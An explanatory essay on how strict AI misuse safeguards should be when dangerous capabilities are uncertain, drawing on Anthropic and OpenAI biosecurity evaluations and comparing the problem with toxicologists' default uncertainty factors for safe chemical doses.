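# How conservative misuse safeguards should be when an AI model's capabilities are uncertain

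## The decision and the terms it needs

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. They also add misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using a model to cause such harm. Stricter safeguards stop more misuse but also interfere with more harmless work, so a developer would like to match them to how dangerous the model is. The tests often leave that uncertain, so the developer, or a regulator writing rules for developers, has to choose how strict the safeguards should be without knowing how strict they need to be.

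Anthropic was in this position in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its reason, which was that the model's knowledge of such weapons had kept improving and "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 was the name of the stricter standard). Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests put the model below the threshold.

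The policy required that standard for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it, so uncertainty about a model's capabilities was itself a reason for caution. How far was sufficient remained a matter of judgment. That distance is the safety margin, the gap a developer deliberately keeps between the capabilities testers measured and the level at which it judges the risk unacceptable.

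The problem recurred in 2026 at the next biological threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about the model's successor "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and kept its existing biological safeguards for general users.

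### Safeguards, tests and thresholds

The simplest misuse safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists this alongside monitoring users' inputs and the model's outputs. Classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to spot dangerous content, do much of the monitoring. Developers can also check who holds an account and restrict access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable is for everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme.

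A dangerous-capability test gives the model a task that stands in for a step towards causing harm, and scores the result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's tests, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own work. Testers use stand-ins because they cannot measure a model's ability by having it help make a real pathogen.

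Developers compare such results with their capability thresholds, which most company safety policies contain, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic, for example, has two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Neither definition contains a test score, so someone has to judge which scores show that a model could "meaningfully help". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio doubts that biology will offer a clear line. Its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that danger will probably emerge by degrees, because real harm still requires materials, equipment and physical work.

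Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model that fails a laboratory-planning question on one quick try may get it right with a search tool, a better prompt and twenty attempts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the factors that substantially change results. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or weak elicitation.

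Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Testers get around this by using versions without safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied one variant with its biological safeguards removed, one with only the classifiers switched off, and others with all safeguards on. SecureBio found that an early variant without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated one that refused them all. The testers had 18 days between first access and their final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after that.

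Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model than without it. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a trial on planning how to acquire a weapon. People without Opus 4 scored 25%, and those with it scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%. The post adds that Anthropic had set its risk threshold at 5 times. Five times 25% is 125%, so the post infers that the scoring scale must run past 100%; if it does not, no model could have reached the threshold against that control group. Although uplift was only about half the stated threshold, Anthropic still said that it could not rule out the need for the stricter standard.

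### The two errors

Whatever the developer chooses, it chooses before it knows which column of this table it is in.

| | Model is below the threshold | Model is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary safeguards** | A good match | Too weak: the model can help someone cause serious harm |
| **Stricter safeguards** | Too strict: legitimate work suffers for little protection | A good match, though some harmless requests still fail |

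The bottom right-hand cell matters because a classifier makes its own mistakes, even on a model that plainly needs one. It blocks some harmless requests (false positives) and lets some dangerous ones through (false negatives).

Claude Fable 5 shows how much legitimate work strict safeguards can block. When the model came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the burden was very uneven. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to an older, less capable model instead. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users reported that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. In August a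 retrained classifier cut the number of queries diverted to the older model by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

The launch setting was not clearly a mistake. Anthropic had test results indicating that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and the alternative it describes was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Much of the overblocking also occurred because the classifier could not yet tell a patient's question about lab results from a weapons question, a problem that better capability tests would not have fixed.

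There is less evidence about safeguards that are too weak, partly because serious harm is rare and partly because a developer may never learn what a user did with an answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In these cases, scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, but the evidence doesn't show that it did.

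For single requests, testers can at least count both kinds of mistake. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 prompts written by specialists and scores refusals of hazardous prompts separately from answers to benign ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusals and zero for benign answers. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

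Blocked work is frequent and visible, and a developer can often undo the block with an update, as Anthropic did in August, but nobody can undo an attack. This is a strong reason to lean towards strictness, but how strict to be also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much misuse the extra safeguards would stop. Engineers face a similar problem when they decide how strong to make a bridge. Hansson's *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia entry on the numbers by which designers multiply a load or divide a dose to be safe, describes the same trade-off in trees. A thick trunk helps a tree survive storms, but the tree may lose the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours.

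### The toxicologist's version

Toxicologists have to estimate how much of a chemical people can safely take in every day, usually without good data on people, so they start from animal studies. *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a hypothetical study in which rats receive 1, 5 or 25 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. At 25 milligrams, they gain 20% less weight than untreated rats and develop enlarged, fatty livers. At 5 milligrams, they show small changes that the agency does not count as harmful. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which no harmful effect was seen, is therefore 5 milligrams.

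The word "observed" matters because a NOAEL depends on both the chemical and the experiment, much as a capability score depends on both the model and the people who tested it. EPA notes that a study with few animals is less likely to detect effects at low doses, and that wide gaps between doses can make the NOAEL lower than it would be in a finer-grained study. Slides from the Society for Risk Analysis, SRA (2020), add that a NOAEL does not specify the size of the effect at that dose.

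The NOAEL serves as the point of departure, the measured result from which an extrapolation starts. (In AI the point of departure would be a score in a capability test.) The toxicologist then divides it by uncertainty factors, each of which allows for one gap between the study and the people to be protected:

reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (UF₁ × UF₂ × … × UFₙ)

The reference dose, which other bodies call the acceptable or tolerable daily intake, is the daily human dose that toxicologists judge to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. One factor of 10 usually allows for the possibility that humans are more sensitive than the test animals, and another for the fact that some people are more sensitive than others. Together they make 100, a figure that two US government toxicologists proposed in 1954. With a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg/day:

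10 mg/kg/day ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg/day

For someone who weighs 70 kilograms that comes to 7 milligrams a day.

Each of those tens is a default that toxicologists use when they lack adequate data on the particular case. When they have the data, they can replace the default with a data-derived factor, which is calculated from them. Where researchers know well how sensitive people respond, as they do for fluoride's effect on teeth, EPA allows the whole divisor to be as small as 1.

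The AI developer and the toxicologist both rely on tests that differ from the situation they care about, because testing the real situation would cause the harm they want to prevent. Both therefore have to decide how far to stay below what they measured, and the downsides grow as that margin widens.

The protection goal, meaning the size and frequency of harm that a limit should prevent, is a separate choice. The EPA's definition of a reference dose leaves this goal vague. Its factsheet on the industrial chemicals known as GenX (EPA, 2023) still describes a dose "likely to be without an appreciable risk" and gives no number for "appreciable". For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) shows what a numerical goal could look like. It gives a sample argument, purely as an illustration, in which a system's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that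 kills at least 1,000 people is at least 1 in 10 million per year.

### Median, percentile, spread and the log scale

An uncertainty factor is a single number used in place of a quantity that varies. Suppose toxicologists knew, for several hundred chemicals, how many times lower the harmless dose is in people than in rats. In this invented example, the median ratio is 4, with half of the ratios below it and half above, and the 95th percentile is 20, which 95% of the ratios do not exceed. The spread is the 95th percentile divided by the median, which is 5 here. This means that for one chemical in twenty, the gap between rats and people is more than five times the typical gap.

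Suppose the toxicologist has only rat data for a new chemical of the same general sort. If the toxicologist divides the rat NOAEL by 20, there is a 95% chance that the resulting dose is harmless to people. This 95% is the limit's coverage, the probability that it meets its protection goal. Dividing by 10 instead gives a coverage of about 83%, if the ratios follow a lognormal distribution.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve. This is a natural shape for ratios, which cannot fall below zero and which often result from several influences multiplying one another. On a log scale equal distances mean equal multiples, so the 5th percentile lies as many times below the median as the 95th lies above it. In the example that puts it at 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. On an ordinary scale the curve is lopsided, with a long tail of high values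 that pulls the average up to about 6.5, well above the median of 4. If s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm, then

spread = 10^(1.645 × s)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile.

Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which is why people who combine uncertainty factors work with them. For fixed numbers this is only a convenience: 10 × 10 = 100 becomes 1 + 1 = 2. For uncertain numbers it changes the answer. When two independent lognormal quantities multiply, their medians multiply too, but their spreads combine by a different rule:

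(log S)² = (log S₁)² + (log S₂)²

If two gaps each have a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10, each spread is 10, whose logarithm is 1. The logarithm of the combined spread is then √2, or about 1.41, so the combined spread is about 26. Multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives 100, which is the 99th percentile of the product. The combined spread is smaller because a chemical with an unusually large gap in one respect will usually have a more ordinary one in the other. This holds if the gaps are independent, but if they tend to be large together, the combined spread rises towards 100.

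## How toxicologists derive a safe dose from default factors

Regulators mostly set safe doses by dividing a starting dose by fixed default factors rather than by working with distributions. The hard parts are choosing the starting dose and deciding how large the factors should be.

### Choosing the effect and the starting dose

Toxicologists usually test a chemical in several species and record its effects on weight, blood, organs, behaviour and offspring. They then pick the critical effect, the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose. They reason that a limit low enough to prevent this effect will prevent the others too.

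Deciding which effects count as harmful takes judgment. IPCS, a chemical safety programme based at the World Health Organization (WHO), discussed the problem in its 1987 guidance on food additives. If rats on a high dose gain less weight, the chemical may be poisoning them, or it may just make their food taste bad. A liver that grows while breaking down large amounts of a chemical may only be adapting. For unclear cases, IPCS recommended further experiments such as paired feeding, in which untreated animals get only as much food as the treated ones ate.

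When studies in two species disagree, toxicologists normally use the result from the more sensitive species. IPCS allowed exceptions where one study was clearly better or longer, or where data on metabolism showed that the other species was more like people.

The lowest starting dose does not always lead to the lowest limit, because some studies need larger factors than others. Suppose a two-year study gives a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg/day and needs a total factor of 100, while a three-month study of a different effect gives a NOAEL of 30 mg/kg/day and needs a factor of 1,000. The limits are 0.1 and 0.03 mg/kg/day, so the study with the higher NOAEL sets the stricter limit. The European Union's chemicals agency therefore suggests that assessors sometimes calculate limits from several studies before choosing one (ECHA, 2010).

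EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) describes the case of methylmercury, which harms the developing brain. Researchers in the Faroe Islands gave children four tests and analysed each in three ways, which produced twelve possible starting doses between about 0.45 and 1.9 micrograms per kilogram per day. Dividing these by a total factor of 10 gives candidate limits from roughly 0.045 to 0.19. The factor could be that small because the data came from people. EPA judged that its candidates, including some from a New Zealand study, converged on 0.1.

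The usual starting dose is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Its main weakness is that it has to be one of the doses tested. In ECHA's example, animals receive 5, 10, 50 or 200 mg/kg/day, and harm appears at 50 and 200. The NOAEL is therefore 10, although the highest harmless dose could be anywhere from 10 to just under 50.

It could also be below 10. A typical long-term study has about 50 animals in each group, and EPA puts the smallest effect such a study can detect at around 10% of the animals. (Five affected animals against none in the control group is about the fewest that a standard statistical test can distinguish from chance.) If the 10 mg dose harmed two animals out of 50, toxicologists might well still report it as the NOAEL. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) mentions NOAELs that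 corresponded to effects as large as 25%. Small studies miss more harm, so the method also gives companies an incentive to run them.

Sometimes even the lowest dose tested causes harm, so there is no NOAEL. Toxicologists then start from that dose, called the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL), and apply an extra factor to lower it. The LOAEL is a poor starting point because the study gives no direct evidence of how far below it the harm continues. ECHA considers a LOAEL reliable only if the harm decreases very steeply as the dose drops.

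The benchmark dose avoids some of these problems. The toxicologist fits a curve to the results at all the doses and finds the dose at which a chosen share of animals, often 10%, would respond. The lower end of the confidence interval around that dose becomes the starting dose. Suppose that in ECHA's example 4% of animals responded at 10 mg and 24% at 50 mg. The curve might reach 10% at about 20 mg, and the starting dose would be somewhat lower. A larger study narrows the interval and so raises the starting dose, which gives companies a reason to run better experiments.

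Benchmark doses have weaknesses too. ECHA points out that the classical study design, with three dose groups and a control group, is poorly suited to curve-fitting, especially if only the top dose causes harm. Spreading the same animals over more doses would improve the curve but leave too few in each group for a proper NOAEL. A benchmark dose set at a 10% response is also, by definition, a dose at which some animals respond. The EPA's 2002 review panel discussed whether assessors should divide by an extra factor to allow for this, but could not agree.

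### From a list of gaps to a total

EPA's assessors consider five gaps between the study and the people they want to protect:

- from animals to people;
- from average people to sensitive ones;
- from a short study to a lifetime of exposure;
- from a LOAEL to a NOAEL;
- from an incomplete set of studies to a complete one.

Assessors generally use a default factor of 10 for each gap that applies. Where 10 seems too large, EPA uses 3, which is the square root of 10 (about 3.16) rounded down. EPA therefore treats two factors of 3 as multiplying to 10 rather than 9. For missing studies, assessors often use 3 if they lack either a prenatal exposure study or a two-generation reproduction study, and may use 10 if they lack both.

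The second gap reflects what EPA calls variability, or real differences between individuals, while the others reflect uncertainty, or a lack of knowledge. More research can reduce the uncertainty about how rats compare with people, but people will still differ from one another. The panel wanted assessors to reduce the factor for this second gap only when their data represented the most susceptible groups.

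Assessors can depart from the defaults, and for some substances they have to. IPCS warned that 100 was not "immutable" and gave nutrients as one reason. Vitamin A, vitamin D and iron can become toxic at less than ten times the recommended intake, so a limit set 100 times below the harmful dose would leave people malnourished. IPCS also said that assessors might need a larger factor, or might have to keep an additive out of food, if it caused irreversible defects in unborn animals.

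Finally, assessors multiply the factors. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000, which the EPA panel called inappropriate, partly because the gaps overlap and partly because a chemical with so many unknowns probably lacks enough data for any reference dose. The panel recommended a maximum of 3,000 and advised against setting a reference dose when four or more gaps each need a full factor of 10. Assessors need a rule for when to stop dividing and ask for more studies, because a dose divided by 100,000 looks just as precise as one divided by 100.

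EPA's long-standing reference dose for ethylbenzene, a solvent that also occurs in petrol, shows the whole calculation with a total factor of 1,000. It rests on a study from 1956 in which rats received the chemical by stomach tube, five days a week, for about six months. At 408 mg/kg they developed changes in the liver and kidneys, and at 136 mg/kg they did not. The agency first averaged the NOAEL over the whole week:

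136 × 5/7 ≈ 97 mg/kg/day

It then divided by 10 for the step from rats to people, 10 for differences among people, and 10 because six months is much shorter than a rat's lifetime:

97 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) ≈ 0.1 mg/kg/day

The study had a NOAEL, so the fourth gap did not apply. EPA also applied no factor for missing studies. If the same NOAEL had come from a lifetime study, the limit would have been ten times higher.

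### Where the tens came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the factor of 100 in 1954 for additives and contaminants in food. According to Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, the two toxicologists meant it to cover differences between species and between individuals, the greater sensitivity of sick people compared with healthy laboratory animals, and the chance that several chemicals in food would make one another more harmful.

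According to EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a page from Oregon State University, the toxicologists who chose the factor of 100 thought that species usually differed by a factor of two or three, and that sensitive people differed from the average person by a factor of no more than about ten. Together those make 20 to 30, which would leave a factor of three to five for everything else. The 100 is a reasonable guess at the right order of magnitude rather than the result of a calculation.

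A joint expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the factor of 100 in June 1957. In wording quoted by Martin and colleagues, the committee called the number arbitrary but considered that it gave an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". It too listed several reasons, including the difficulty of estimating how much of an additive people eat. The committee kept the same number even though it applied the factor to doses per kilogram of body weight, whereas Lehman and Fitzhugh had measured the chemical per kilogram of food. The two measures are not equivalent, because rats eat much more for their weight than people do.

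The reasons for the factor of 100 changed as well. Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists came to treat it as the product of two factors of 10, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people, which left nothing to cover mixtures. When a joint FAO/WHO meeting on pesticides considered mixtures in 1981, it decided that they required no change in the general method. Martin and colleagues point out that the meeting based this decision on the unlimited number of possible combinations and the scarcity of data, not on 100 being large enough to cover mixtures. Some regulators have since assumed that the factor protects against mixtures anyway, but the two factors of 10 do not support that claim.

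Regulators added the other factors one at a time, as they met chemicals with worse data. Dourson and Stara report that the FDA used a factor of 1,000 when it had only short studies in two species, and 2,000 when it had short studies in only one. In 1977 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a factor of only 10 where good studies of long-term human intake existed, because these made it unnecessary to extrapolate from animals. EPA added its factor for a missing NOAEL in 1980, at first allowing any value between 1 and 10. Regulators took the original 100 as given each time, so any error in it carries over to the larger totals used today.

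In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the US Congress required EPA to use another factor of 10 for pesticides, to protect infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different factor would be safe. The EPA panel thought that the existing five factors would cover most of the same concerns if assessors applied them properly, so adding the new factor automatically to every reference dose would have counted some of those concerns twice.

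The FAO/WHO food additives committee responded to missing data differently. When it believed an additive was safe for the few years needed to finish more studies, but was not confident it was safe over a lifetime, it often set a temporary limit, usually with double the normal factor, and told the manufacturer which studies it wanted and by when. IPCS judged that this had worked reasonably well and had caused no known safety problems. But manufacturers often missed the deadlines, and the committee extended some temporary limits for long periods and withdrew others when the data never came.

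### Splitting the tens, and what agencies use now

A single factor of 10 for the step from animals to people is hard to improve with partial knowledge. A toxicologist might know that people clear a chemical from the blood three times more slowly than rats do, but not whether human organs are more sensitive to it. In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each factor of 10 into a factor of 4 for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of a chemical) and a factor of 2.5 for toxicodynamics (what the chemical does to the body). An assessor with good data on one part could then replace that part alone.

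The evidence behind the 4 and the 2.5 was thin. For differences among people in toxicokinetics, Martin and colleagues explain, Renwick had data on one artificial sweetener and six drugs in healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. On a normal distribution, that puts the 99th percentile at up to

1 + 2.33 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9 times the mean

and he raised this to 4 because the studies were small. For toxicodynamics his data would have supported more than 2.5, but he argued that people vary more in their response to a drug aimed at one receptor than in their response to a general poison. For the step from animals to people, he conceded that the limited data could justify a factor of 10 for toxicokinetics alone.

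If Renwick had followed those data and kept 2.5 for toxicodynamics, the factor for that step would have been 25, and limits set with the old factor of 10 would have looked two and a half times too high. He instead chose subfactors whose product was still 100, so that adopting them "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" This was a sensible way to introduce a new method without reopening decades of decisions, but because he fitted the subfactors to the 100, they are not independent evidence for it.

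IPCS adopted the scheme in 1994 with one change. It saw no reason to think that people differ more in toxicokinetics than in toxicodynamics, so it split the factor of 10 for differences between people evenly into 3.2 × 3.2. It kept 4 × 2.5 for extrapolating from animals to people.

Agencies can also deal with part of the difference between species by adjusting for body size. Small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight, and across mammals metabolic rate rises roughly with body weight to the power of 3/4. The dose per kilogram that has the same effect therefore falls with weight to the power of 1/4. For a 250-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, the adjustment is

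(70 ÷ 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 4

Martin and colleagues give scaling factors of 7 for mice, 2.4 for rabbits and 1.4 for dogs. ECHA multiplies each species' scaling factor by 2.5 to cover the remaining differences, for a total of 10 for rats, 17.5 for mice and 3.5 for dogs. In 2002, EPA's panel described the same scaling as a possible option for swallowed chemicals, combined with a factor of 3 for the remaining differences. EPA later recommended the scaling in separate guidance.

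| Gap | WHO | US EPA | ECHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 10 (4 × 2.5) | 10, or 3 after a separate dose adjustment | 2.5 × body-size number (10 for rats) |
| Differences among people | 10 (3.2 × 3.2) | 10 | 10 (5 for workers) |
| Short study to lifetime | Case by case | 10 | 2 for a 90-day study |
| LOAEL to NOAEL | Case by case | 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Missing studies | Case by case | 3 or 10 | Usually 1 |

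The agencies agree on the original factor of 100, at least for rats, and differ mainly on the factors added later. Suppose the only good study of a chemical is a 90-day test in rats with a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg/day, and no other gap in the data requires a factor. EPA's traditional defaults multiply to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which gives a limit of 0.01 mg/kg/day. ECHA's multiply to 4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 200, which gives a limit of 0.05 mg/kg/day. The whole fivefold difference comes from the factor for extrapolating from three months of exposure to a lifetime, which is 10 for EPA and 2 for ECHA.

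## Whether the default factors protect as much as intended

The factors of 10 began as guesses. In 1983 Dourson and Stara, two toxicologists at EPA, checked them against the data then available. They concluded in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that the factors were less arbitrary than people commonly thought, and that several were larger than necessary for a typical chemical. Some critics have since argued that multiplying several cautious numbers gives needlessly low limits, and others that the numbers were never especially cautious.

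### Evidence for the tens

Dourson and Stara had little human data on differences among people, so they used 490 lethality tests in rats. Each test gives a slope, which measures how fast deaths rise with dose. If the slope is steep, a small cut in the dose takes a group of rats from many deaths to almost none. Dourson and Stara calculated how far the dose that kills half the rats would have to fall before it killed only the most sensitive 1 in 750 or so, who sit three standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve:

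required factor = 10^(3 ÷ slope)

A slope of 3 requires a factor of exactly 10. About 92% of the tests had steeper slopes, so a factor of 10 was more than enough for those chemicals. The average slope was 7.8, which requires a factor of only 2.4.

Their evidence on short studies was more direct. They compared studies lasting about three months on average with two-year studies in 52 cases, all in rats or dogs. In more than half, the dose in the long study was lower by a factor of two or less, and in about 96% the factor was below 10. They also compared LOAELs with NOAELs, and none of the ratios exceeded 10, while 96% were 5 or less.

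The step from animals to people had the weakest support. Dourson and Stara relied mainly on the assumption that species are equally sensitive per unit of body surface. On that assumption, people are about 6 times as sensitive as rats per kilogram of body weight and about 13 times as sensitive as mice, so a factor of 10 would be too small for a typical mouse study. The few direct comparisons varied widely. For metallic poisons, the toxic dose in rats was 2.5 to 152 times the toxic dose in people.

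To show how much the defaults add, Dourson and Stara took a NOAEL of 100 mg/kg/day from a short study in mice. With three default factors of 10, the limit is

100 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.10 mg/kg/day

With the average adjustment for each gap instead, it is

100 ÷ (2.4 × 13.3 × 2.0) ≈ 1.6 mg/kg/day

They suggested that regulators publish both numbers as a range. The default limit is 16 times lower, but some of that difference is justified. Average adjustments fit a typical chemical, so a regulator who always used them would set the limit too high for about half of all chemicals.

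Dourson and Stara also acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Laboratory rats vary much less than people do, and deaths are a poor proxy for the first signs of harm. They cited Russian estimates of a sixfold difference in sensitivity among children for fluorine and nitrates, and a three- to fivefold difference between children and adults. Multiplying these gives 18 to 30, well above the default of 10.

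### The charge of compounded conservatism

If each factor of 10 really is large enough for 95% of chemicals, though, the product of several is large enough for many more than 95%. Two independent lognormal gaps with medians of 1 need a total factor of only 26 for 95% coverage, while two factors of 10 give 100, and the difference grows with every gap. The third column below comes from *Interpretation of Margins of Exposure for Genotoxic Carcinogens* (2013), a report for the UK's Food Standards Agency, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

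| Gaps | Product of tens | Factor needed for 95% coverage | Chemicals for which the product is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | about 1 in 450 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Long chains of factors are common. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* (2026) covers 46 Japanese intake limits, of which 21 used a total factor of 1,000 and only 8 used 100.

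Swartout, Price and colleagues made the same argument in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose* (1997), with assumptions closer to how EPA uses its factors. They gave every gap a minimum of 1, a median of about 3 and a 95th percentile of 10, and simulated the products. For two gaps, 100 was again near the 99th percentile. For three, the 99th percentile was only about 500, half the standard 1,000. However, they chose these distributions to match EPA's practice rather than measurements, so their result depends on a factor of 10 being protective on its own and isn't evidence that it is.

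Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, did use measurements. For differences among people they took the 490 rat tests, in which 10 was the 92nd percentile, and for the step from animals to people they used comparisons between aquatic species. They set both medians at 1. The standard deviations of the natural logarithms were then 1.64 and 1.66, which combine to

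√(1.64² + 1.66²) ≈ 2.33

and the 95th percentile of the product is

e^(1.645 × 2.33) ≈ 46

On these figures, a factor of 46 gives 95% coverage and the usual factor of 100 gives about 98%. Martin and colleagues list the 2.33 as a geometric standard deviation, but 46 follows only if 2.33 is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Gaylor and Kodell called factors of 10 "reasonable and conservative".

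Gaylor and Kodell also suggested simpler totals that would cover at least 95% of chemicals: 33 for one gap, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four. The 33 implies that a single factor of 10 is too small, which counts against the view that the tens are generous. With two gaps, the extra caution from multiplying happens to make up for this. With three or four, multiplying tens gives 1,000 or 10,000, far more than the suggested totals. Their data therefore support the complaint about those larger totals much better than a complaint about the original 100.

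### Medians above 1

Both the table and the figure of 46 assume medians of 1, meaning that there is no gap for a typical chemical. FSA points out that this cannot be right for differences among people. The factor compares a typical person with a sensitive one, who by definition reacts to a lower dose, so the ratio always exceeds 1. For the step from animals to people, Martin and colleagues found that measured medians agree fairly well with the body-size scaling factors, such as 4 for rats.

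This matters because a difference that every chemical shares does not average out. If people are typically four times as sensitive as rats, and sensitive people typically three times as sensitive as other people, a typical chemical needs a factor of 12 before the assessor allows for any uncertainty. FSA recalculated the two-gap example with higher medians, keeping both 95th percentiles at 10. The factor needed for 95% coverage rose from 26 to 39 when both medians were 2, to 67 when they were 5, and to 94 when they were 9. The last figure is close to the 100 obtained by multiplying the two tens.

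The result also depends on whether the two gaps are independent. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the original 26 becomes 54. FSA knew of no studies that had measured such correlations, so independence remains an assumption.

FSA also reworked Gaylor and Kodell's four-gap calculation, using distributions it considered sounder and allowing for the small size of the datasets. The individual factors of 10 tended to fall short of 95% coverage, while the combined factor of 10,000 reached about 97%. FSA thought it unlikely that 10,000 would cover fewer than 90% of chemicals. The factors still compound somewhat in this result, but far less than the 1 in 2,000 in the table suggests.

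### How often 100 is too small

Martin and colleagues compared several estimates of how often the basic factor of 100 is too small. These ranged from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%, depending on the data and the test animal. Martin and colleagues gave most weight to data from *A probabilistic effect assessment model for hazardous substances at the workplace* (Schneider, Schuhmacher-Wolz and colleagues, 2006), because these included measurements in people and an adjustment for body size. From those data, they calculated that 100 is too small for roughly 15 to 20% of chemicals when the starting dose comes from rats. Covering 95% of chemicals would take a factor of about 330.

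The next table shows this result alongside three others, all for rats. Vermeire and colleagues (1999) and Hasegawa and colleagues (2010) are two of the other analyses that Martin and colleagues reviewed.

| Analysis | Data on animals versus people | Data on differences among people | Median total gap | Chemicals for which 100 is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaylor and Kodell | Aquatic species compared with each other | Lethality tests in rats | 1 | About 2% |
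| Hasegawa and colleagues | 63 cancer drugs in animals and patients | 18 chemicals in newborn and young rats | 12 | About 4% |
| Vermeire and colleagues | 184 substances in mice, rats and dogs | None: an assumed distribution | 16 | 12% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 63 cancer drugs in animals and patients | Measurements in mostly healthy adults | 15 | 15–20% |

The medians explain why Gaylor and Kodell's answer is so low, but not why Hasegawa's and Schneider's differ. Those two analyses used the same kind of drug data for the step from animals to people and have similar medians. They differ on variation among people, where the 95th percentile is about 5 in Hasegawa's data and 44 in Schneider's. Hasegawa's data compare newborn rats with slightly older ones, which captures only the effect of age, in animals bred to be alike, so Schneider's data look like the better guide.

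The cancer drug data are still far from ideal. Doctors inject most cancer drugs, so the comparison leaves out differences in how the gut and liver deal with a swallowed chemical. The human doses also come from short treatments of seriously ill patients, who are probably more sensitive than healthy adults. Doctors accept doses that harm some of these patients. Many of the drugs attack dividing cells directly, unlike most industrial chemicals.

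Some of the measured variation between species is also noise. In a set of 58 compounds, the ratio of the mouse NOAEL to the rat NOAEL had a 95th percentile of 15.5. When researchers instead compared doses estimated from fitted curves, the 95th percentile fell to 5.6. NOAELs vary with the doses experimenters choose to test, so anyone who treats all the variation as a real difference between species will overestimate the factor needed.

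The choice of test animal also makes a large difference. Baird and colleagues (1996) examined 126 EPA reference doses and estimated that 98% of those based on dogs were low enough to give about 95% coverage, compared with 39% of those based on rats and 23% of those based on mice. Dogs are closer to people in size, so a fixed factor of 10 leaves a larger margin for other sources of uncertainty.

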